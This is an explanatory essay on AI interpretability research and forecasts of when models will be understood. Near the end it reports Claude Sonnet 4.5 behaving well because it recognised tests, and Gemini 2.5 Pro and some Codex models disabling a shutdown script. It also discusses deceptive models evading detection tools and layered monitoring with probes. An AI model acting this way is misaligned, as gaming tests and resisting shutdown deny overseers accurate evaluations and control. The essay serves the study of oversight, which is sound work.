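# How long it will take to understand AI models, and why they remain opaque

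## What it means to understand a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. To process a sentence or an image, a computer turns it into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and reads an answer off the last layer. Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and a training procedure, but they don't set the weights by hand. The training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps so that the answers improve. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights. Interpretability is research into what such a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers disagree about how far this work has come, how long the rest will take, and whether anyone can complete it.

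Someone who has a model's weights can read every number, rerun any calculation and inspect each intermediate result, and still have no idea what the numbers are for. In ordinary software, a person wrote each function. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that option. When a language model summarises a financial document, he says, nobody can explain at a precise level why it chose one word over another. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), this is because developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

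Researchers trained a network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, although they could have printed every weight from the start.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers may explain more every year and still fall behind if models gain abilities faster than researchers can explain them.

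### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious place to start reading a network is the neuron, a unit that outputs one number for each input. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A model's activations are the numbers its units output for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

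Researchers can't simply label each neuron with the one thing it stands for, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An earlier image model contained a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have therefore largely moved from neurons to *features*. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one property of the input, such as a topic or a place. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation must predict that the property is present, and changing that activation must change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

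According to the *superposition* hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, which here means a fixed ratio between the two neurons' outputs.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
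| Computer code | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A recipe that activates the recipe feature at strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4). Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to French and to recipes, and neuron 2 to code and to recipes. French at strength 3 together with code at strength 4 would also produce (3, 4). The two activations are not enough to tell these cases apart, because there are three unknown feature strengths and only two equations. But if each feature appears in one passage out of a thousand, independently of the others, a recipe alone is about a thousand times as likely as French and code together. A later layer that treats (3, 4) as a recipe will therefore almost always be right, though it will be wrong when the activations come from code with French comments.

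With only two neurons, the third direction has to overlap heavily with the other two. Large models have thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular and interfere with each other only slightly. The scheme still depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. A network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, which gives an average loss (the error score that training reduces) of ¾ ln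 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires for both.

A *circuit* is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In Amodei's example from an image model, a neuron that detects cars combines input from neurons that detect wheels in the lower part of the object with other visual signals. Barez and colleagues formally describe the whole computation as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information. They define a circuit as a part of that graph.

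### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, unlike the invented example where the three directions were given, nobody knows beforehand what the directions are or how many there are. To find them, researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts.

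Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place inside it. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion of them from a layer with 512 neurons. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, converts x into a list f that has one entry for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a table of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, so that each feature is either off or on at some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from f:

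x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the table D is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activations x̂ are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has neurons. The largest that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 features for those 512 neurons.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

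‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalizes lost information. The term ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths in f. It pushes most of them to zero, so each x is described by only a few features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. At λ = 0 the SAE could spread every x over a huge number of meaningless features, and at a very high λ it would switch every feature off.

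For the earlier pair (3, 4), with λ = 1 and no offset, a recipe feature at strength 5 rebuilds the pair exactly, and so does the mixture of French at 3 and code at 4. The first term of the loss is therefore zero for both. The second term is 5 for the recipe and 7 for the mixture, so the loss is lower for the description with one feature.

The penalty uses the sum of the features' strengths as a substitute for the number of active features. Counting them would be more direct, but training works by making small changes and following their effect on the loss, and the count does not change when a strength changes slightly. However, the sum also penalises a feature for being strongly on. In the example, the loss is lowest when the SAE gives the recipe feature a strength of 4.5 instead of 5, which raises the squared error by 0.25 but lowers the penalty by 0.5. Barez and colleagues describe this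 shrinkage effect and several later designs that avoid it, including one that keeps only the k strongest features for each input and needs no penalty on strength. An SAE could also lower the original loss by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which leaves x̂ unchanged and halves the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

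The resulting features are directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. They can then test the label by raising or lowering the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary useful for interpretation if people can describe when each feature is active, if its effects on later layers fit that description, and if the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. A low loss doesn't guarantee any of this, and it doesn't show that the model itself computes with the features in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues remained agnostic about whether the model does.

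### Three goals that forecasts run together

A prediction that people will "understand" AI models by some date may mean that people can explain one output, reliably detect a class of problem, or reverse-engineer a whole model by then. These achievements differ greatly in difficulty and require different evidence.

Explaining one output means saying why a model gave a particular answer to a particular question. An explanation counts if it names the features and connections that produced the answer, and if altering them changes the answer as predicted. The second condition matters because an explanation can sound right and be wrong. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that researchers trace for a single query from circuits for a capability, which have to reproduce the model's performance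 on a whole set of queries. Explaining one output takes only a single-query circuit, which may not apply to the next query. Most current methods explain only the choice of one token (a word or a piece of one), and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

A detection tool has to work on cases that nobody has examined yet. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" of a model that has a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as tendencies to deceive or to seek power. A reasonable standard would be a blind trial in which testers plant or identify problems in a set of models. The tool would have to find a stated share of those problems with few false alarms, and maintain that rate on new models. It could pass without anyone knowing the mechanism behind a fault. For example, a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations,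 might flag deceptive answers while the reason for the deception remains unknown. Showing that a model has no faults is harder than finding one. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they count proof of absence among the tasks for which studying the internals is most needed.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering a network as breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Reverse-engineering a whole model would require a description that covers nearly all of its computation and predicts its behaviour on untried inputs. Researchers could check the description by running it in place of the model and measuring how much performance drops.

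Their definition of understanding a network is looser than this. It requires knowing the network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals such as finer control. Someone who takes these other goals as the standard can claim success long before someone who insists on prediction.

A complete account of a model would presumably make detection far easier, but success at detection, or at explaining single answers, implies much less about the model as a whole. Barez and colleagues caution that even a correct and well-tested account of a mechanism does not automatically let people control the behaviour it produces.

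### Interpretability, explainability and disclosure

All three goals belong to interpretability, and the last belongs to its *mechanistic* branch, which studies a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. *Explainability* means giving people reasons for a model's output that they can use, whether or not those reasons describe its internal workings. *Disclosure* is what a developer reveals about a model's data, training, weights and testing.

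If a lender rejects a loan applicant based on a model's output, a letter citing the applicant's high debt ratio provides explainability, because the applicant can dispute the figure or pay down the debt. Interpretability concerns whether the model's computation used the debt ratio at all. Disclosure covers what data the developer trained the model on and how the developer tested it. Any of these may be missing while the others are present. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, may be as poorly understood as a closed one. A company's secrecy about its models is a separate source of opacity, and no advance in interpretability would remove it.

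"Interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meaning across fields. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use interpretability only for the structure of a model and explainability for the link between that structure and existing scientific knowledge. They hold that explaining a model requires first interpreting at least part of it, and by that standard the lender's letter would not count as an explanation. They also class proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users have no access to them, which makes disclosure a condition of both.

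### From early critiques to language models

Researchers were trying to see what networks learn before this vocabulary existed. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over several units. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image network had learned and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones.

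By 2016, many researchers claimed that their models were interpretable, but few said what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas. He thought people wanted interpretability when a good test score failed to capture what they needed from a model. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

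Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation, such as a verbal reason or a heat map over an image, can be informative without revealing the mechanism. Transparency could mean that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has provable properties. Lipton also argued that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, contrary to the common view that simple kinds of model are interpretable by nature. No person will ever step through a model with billions of weights, so the work on features and circuits is best read as pursuing the second sense of transparency, in which each part has an intuitive meaning.

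The Explainable AI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) mainly funded work on explanation. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. It aimed to produce AI systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Some teams built models with a more readable structure, some trained networks to produce explanations alongside their answers, and some fitted a simpler model to imitate an opaque one.

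The programme's most distinctive product was evidence about people. About 12,700 took part in its user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by its manager, Matt Turek. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and could get in the way because they took effort to read. In one study, radiologists saw example images that researchers had selected to teach them how a system diagnosed collapsed lungs. The radiologists then predicted the system's diagnosis better than they predicted the condition itself. This was a success for explainability, and it required no account of the system's internals. The programme also made modest technical gains. For example, a method that checks whether an image classifier relied on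 the right part of a picture raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

One of the contracted teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents that had seemed to perform well after trial-and-error training were too brittle to explain. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were slow to give them up. This work has little bearing on whether a network can be reverse-engineered, because DARPA's focus was on the user who has to decide whether to rely on a system.

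Other researchers studied the mechanisms. Chris Olah, who worked first at Google and then at OpenAI, had been studying the features of image models for several years, and in 2020 he and his colleagues set out a research programme called Circuits, which treated a network as readable features joined by understandable algorithms. According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier researchers had mostly asked why a large network made a particular decision, while these researchers asked how a model solves a general class of problems.

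Olah and Amodei were among those who left to start Anthropic, where in 2021 they turned to language. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helped them in one respect, because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which researchers can split into contributions from individual components. The group soon found mechanisms that copy text and continue patterns. But Amodei writes that while some single neurons had clear meanings, the vast majority were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers therefore could not get far by labelling neurons and tracing their connections.

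In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed in small artificial networks how superposition could produce such a jumble. They saw two ways around it, which were to train models whose features do not overlap, or to recover the features from an existing model with a learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried the first approach at length before turning to the second. Training models that way could eliminate superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason the example with four kinds of text illustrates.

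## The case that understanding will arrive, and the dates given

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to small language models, and by 2025 they had applied them to commercial ones. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He writes that neural networks were for decades widely thought to be inscrutable, but that several recent breakthroughs convinced him there was now a real chance of understanding them. His April 2025 essay gives dates for when that might happen.

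### Amodei's scan and its two dates

Amodei compares the "brain scan" he hopes for to an MRI. A doctor scans a patient to find a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see how the treatment is going. A developer would scan a model for faults, including weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, then adjust the training and scan again.

This only works if the scan stays independent of the treatment. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples a developer holds back from training to check a model on material it hasn't seen. If a developer trained a model directly to look good on the scan, a clean result would no longer be evidence that the model was sound. Using the scan many times to guide changes in training has the same effect more slowly, because each use leaks a little information about the test into training. He therefore recommends treating the scan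 of an important model like a hidden exam.

Amodei's confidence comes mostly from the pace of recent work. A year earlier, he writes, nobody could trace a network's thoughts, and now researchers can follow some of them. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" produces "Austin". In another exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams worked out what it was, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledges that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions. Even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million features would be at most 3% of them.

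He concludes that he "would bet strongly in favor" of interpretability, on its current trajectory, becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

These dates belong to different claims, though readers often merge them. The first, 2030–2035, is a forecast of when Amodei thinks a mature diagnostic tool will probably arrive. The second is a target, and a company can sensibly set a target it expects to miss if aiming for it speeds up the work. The target also covers less, since it is limited to most problems and does not mention very advanced AI. Neither date is for a complete account of how a model works.

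He also fears that the scan will come too late. He thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. So he asks for more interpretability researchers, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He argues that the export limits could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. But on his own figures, if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the scan between 2030 and 2035, the gap would be three to eight years. An extra year or two would be enough only if interpretability arrived near the early end of his range or powerful AI arrived later than he fears.

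### The argument from full access

A more general argument for optimism doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders or any other method. It starts from the fact that researchers can measure everything that happens inside an artificial network. Olah set it out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short note on why his job was so much easier than a neuroscientist's. (He admitted to knowing little about actual neuroscience.)

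A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, with limited control over which ones, and can present a limited number of stimuli. Olah could record every neuron in a network, without noise, while it processed millions of images, and he could return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. Neuroscientists have also put great effort into mapping which neurons in a brain connect to which, but even a finished map would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. In an artificial network, the weights show both.

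Researchers can also intervene. Neuroscientists use optogenetics, which Olah considers a major advance, to temporarily silence neurons or force them to fire. In an artificial network, researchers can easily set any neuron to any value or change a single connection. If they suspect that the Texas feature leads the model from Dallas to Austin, they can set that feature to zero and run the same question again. If "Austin" becomes less likely, the intervention caused the drop, because everything else was identical in both runs. Neuroscientists can't repeat a trial this exactly with a living animal, because it will have learned something or grown tired in the meantime. Olah mentions experiments in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and made a game-playing agent unable to see one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

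The last part of the argument is that discoveries may build on each other. Every brain has different neurons, and a neuroscientist who describes an interesting one soon loses access to it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies. But researchers at different institutions can all study the same artificial network. Olah and his collaborators understood thousands of neurons fairly well in InceptionV1, an image model, including one they knew as a car detector, and they knew how these neurons were connected. Understanding one neuron helps researchers understand its neighbours, because a researcher who understands a neuron's inputs can make a good guess about what it does.

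Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, has since made the same comparison. He says in Urbain's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, a May 2025 report for the news agency AFP, that researchers in effect have "every neuron instrumented". *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, gives further reasons for hope. Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Ho takes this as a sign that networks often organise what they learn in ways people can recognise. He also points out that AI models can do much of the tedious work of sorting and labelling a network's parts, so interpretability tools should improve as models do. He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. If he is right,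 slow progress so far may be due as much to the small size of the field as to the difficulty of the problem.

Olah was writing about image networks, and some of his advantages are weaker in large language models. The networks he studied apply the same weights at every position in an image, so the early visual layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, whereas he estimates that the corresponding region of the human brain has about 150 million. A team can examine 1,000 neurons one at a time, but a large language model has millions, most of them polysemantic. Olah also relied on a technique that starts with random noise and gradually alters it into the image that most activates a chosen neuron. This is harder to do with text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

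Discoveries about InceptionV1 built on one another because many people studied that one fixed model for years, whereas companies replace their language models every few months. Discoveries about an old model will help with a new one only if different networks tend to learn similar features and circuits, a hypothesis researchers call universality. Ho believes it, and cites circuits in vision models that resemble those in the visual cortex. If universality holds only for simple features, such as edges in images, researchers will have to redo much of their work for each model.

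At best, access to a model removes a shortage of data. Researchers had all the data on the clock-arithmetic network and still had to work out its method. Crovella similarly says that researchers still have to find the right way to interrogate the model. In the same AFP report, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls grasping the whole of a large language model "an incredibly ambitious task", somewhat like fully understanding the human brain.

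Perhaps the methods researchers use to interpret brain recordings are inadequate. Lindsay (2022) argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools quickly find what they are looking for, and proposed trying the tools on artificial networks. Full access to these networks also lets researchers check a proposed explanation against the whole system. But if a tool fails there, missing data can't be the reason. I therefore read the comparison with neuroscience as a good reason to think that artificial networks are easier to understand than brains.

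 It doesn't supply a rate of progress, and so it can't supply a date.

### Gao's case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also gives no date, but thinks researchers should aim for full understanding anyway. He published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal opinion in December 2025, after some others in the field had turned to more pragmatic goals.

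His first reason is that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers. He compares this to finding a fault in software. Printing a few values as the program runs gives the programmer a small and possibly misleading clue each time. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, the programmer may notice at once that several assumptions were wrong.

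The second reason is that Gao expects future systems to look very different from current models. Developers who don't know why a safety method works are like someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it runs. They have no idea when it will stop working. Knowing why the method works gives them a better chance of seeing which changes to a model would defeat it.

Gao concedes that nobody has a completely rigorous definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. He would count two kinds of result as progress.

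One test is about features. Suppose a researcher explains a feature as "active on recipes". The researcher uses this explanation alone to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each passage, puts the predictions into the model in place of the real activations, and measures how much worse the model performs. If the feature also fires weakly on chemistry procedures, the predictions will miss that, and the model may do worse on chemistry. If the explanation were complete, the model's performance would not drop.

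The other is about circuits. In a test called causal scrubbing, researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance falls, the explanation has missed something. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think up, so they have to use weaker tests and make progress by passing gradually stronger ones. But a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier one, so few people want to write a paper about it. Gao thinks the field should give rigour more credit.

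As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that is more than 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers of ordinary neurons. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

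The newer circuits also passed a somewhat harder test. In both cases, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. Averages taken only from the kind of sentence under study still contain whatever information those sentences share, which can help the circuit. Gao's team averaged over the whole range of training text, which removes most of that help.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao says in a footnote. His team trained new models from scratch with very few connections, so that their circuits would be simple, while the 2022 team explained a model that already existed. He guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. He admits that neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits, and that his approach can't itself scale to the most capable models.

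He hopes instead that researchers will first build a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. They would then look for patterns that recur inside it, use these to make their methods more efficient, and go on to an interpretable GPT-2. In his view, Anthropic's circuit tracing takes the opposite approach, giving up some rigour to work on frontier models now.

Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but argues that the potential benefit is large enough to justify the work. That is a reasonable argument for funding it, but not evidence that it will succeed. A commenter on his post objected that a model contains far too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Another commenter, who supports the programme, suggested that an approach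 is promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. That is much later than the dates Anthropic and Goodfire have given publicly.

### The forecasts side by side

Ho gave the boldest date. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host asked whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, and in what year. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and told her to hold him to it. He added that the answer might not come in the form of features and circuits, and might require a new conception of a model's basic units of computation. His date thus depends on researchers making a fundamental discovery and applying it to whole models in about three years.

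Ho's business depends on the problem being soluble, and Anthropic is one of its investors. The host, who works for a venture capital firm, joked that 2028 would be just in time for his next funding round. Ho was more careful in his essay of the same year, where he wrote that the timeline is uncertain, that success is not guaranteed, and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

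Anh Nguyen of Auburn University told AFP, as Urbain quotes him, that he agreed that by 2027 "we could have interpretability that reliably detects model biases and harmful intentions". In the version printed by the Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos, Nguyen says this seems likely to him, which is a stronger claim. At least one of the wordings changed in translation or editing, so neither is a reliable guide to how probable he thought it was. The English report also says that Amodei expected the key to "fully deciphering AI" within two years. Anthropic's target had that date but did not mention fully deciphering AI.

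| Speaker | Date stated | What would be true by then | Which goal | Stake | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 (bet) | 2030–2035 | Reliable diagnosis of problems in even very advanced AI | Detection | Runs Anthropic | None in Anthropic's public roadmap of October 2026 |
| Amodei, April 2025 (company goal) | 2027 | Reliable detection of most model problems | Detection | Runs Anthropic | Absent from the same roadmap, neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
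| Ho, to Sequoia Capital, 2025 | 2028 | Researchers "figure it all out" | Reverse-engineering a whole model | Runs Goodfire, which sells interpretability | More cautious in an essay of the same year |
| Nguyen, quoted by Urbain, May 2025 | 2027 | Reliable detection of biases and harmful intentions | Detection | University researcher | No revision in AFP's report |

None of these dates is for explaining a single output. The closest is from Ho, who guessed a few years when the podcast's other host asked how soon a court would call him as a witness to explain why a model had done something. His guess was about when a court would ask, so it is little evidence of whether he could answer.

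Anthropic's published goals for 2026 were less demanding than the 2027 target. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed or changed targets, lists a deadline of 1 October 2026 for using interpretability in the company's checks on new models in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A tool could meet that standard by revealing one important thing that ordinary testing had missed, even if it failed to detect most problems. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, compared with high confidence in the other parts, and warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the model's release date allowed.

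On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the whole goal, which also covered matters unrelated to interpretability. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that the company wants more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. The roadmap reports that interpretability has become an important part of Anthropic's assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence. It doesn't say whether that evidence added anything to what behavioural tests had found. The public version now contains no dated goal for interpretability, but Anthropic redacts parts of it and may have such goals internally.

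The same roadmap is consistent with the faster half of Amodei's timetable. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that develop AI.

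## The case that understanding will stay partial

A common argument for looking inside AI models is that a deceptive model could give its developers the answers they want, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In a personal post in May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, he wrote that he had changed his mind.

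Nanda now expects that no current line of research, whether it studies a model's internals or only its behaviour, will let people check superintelligent systems with high reliability. By high reliability he meant roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei is betting on a reliable diagnostic tool but gave no percentage, so the two may disagree more about how good the tools need to be than about how good they will get.

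### Why a clean result proves little

Nanda is fairly hopeful that interpretability could help show that a model is deceptive. As with behavioural tests, showing that it isn't deceptive is much harder. If researchers search a model for circuits that produce lies and find none, they may have missed them. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly, so the relevant feature may be in the part they lose. Researchers may also have found the feature but mislabelled it. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it.

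Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 models are deceptive, and a tool flags 80% of the deceptive ones and no honest ones. It passes 84 models, 4 of them deceptive, so a model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being deceptive. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the tool would have to flag 99.6% of deceptive models.

Nobody knows how often the tool misses faults in real models. Researchers can measure its miss rate on models in which they have planted a fault, but they have no list of the faults that arose on their own in a real model. Nanda considers this lack of a known right answer an obstacle for the whole field, because researchers must judge their progress by indirect measures.

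Nanda also thinks models contain some clean structure that people can read, along with a "long tail" of special cases, half-learned habits and noisy rules of thumb. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part, in which case a tool could ignore most of the long tail and still find deception. If he is wrong, researchers might have to understand 99% or 99.99% of a model before finding no deception meant much, and he doesn't know which.

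Researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run that part alone and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there, but only if "understood" were defined very strictly. The exact strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that nobody has labelled, so the part researchers kept might include some of what they meant to remove. Thousands of rules that each make sense might also combine to produce behaviour nobody expected.

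Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. It covers research by humans, and he says he can't reason well about what huge numbers of AIs doing research might discover. This is a large exception, because he thinks such AIs will quite possibly exist before superintelligence does.

Until then, he would use interpretability as one safeguard among several. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every answer. When it flags one, it could trigger a slower check, such as a second AI model that reads the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. Interpretability can therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as it misses different cases.

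Nanda discussed this on a podcast with Rob Wiblin in July 2025. Wiblin wrote in his summary that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. On those figures, a tool would catch about 81% of the concepts in use at any moment, which would make it a good layer of defence but is far below 99.9%.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

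In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that their errors showed no sign of going away. Self-repair was another obstacle. When researchers disable one component of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what that component does. Models had also begun to write long chains of thought and use outside tools, which most existing techniques struggle with.

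The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a *proxy task*, a related task on today's models that gives a measurable result. It tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only when those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass.

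Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they could add or subtract while the model ran. They built it from the difference between two contrasting prompts, so that it captured the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same month, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

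The researchers found that their tests were misleading even though they didn't know how Sonnet detects a test. But the direction they subtracted might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, though it says researchers need to check for it. Understanding the mechanism more fully would make the 8% easier to trust.

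Researchers didn't need to look inside Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain why it sometimes resisted being shut down. They gave it a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. Gemini could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

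Partial accounts can also make testable predictions. Researchers supervised by the team compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. The base model could also backtrack fairly well if someone wrote the "Wait" for it. The researchers guessed that the base model already had this skill and that training had taught it when to use it. They tested this by letting the base model write the text while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

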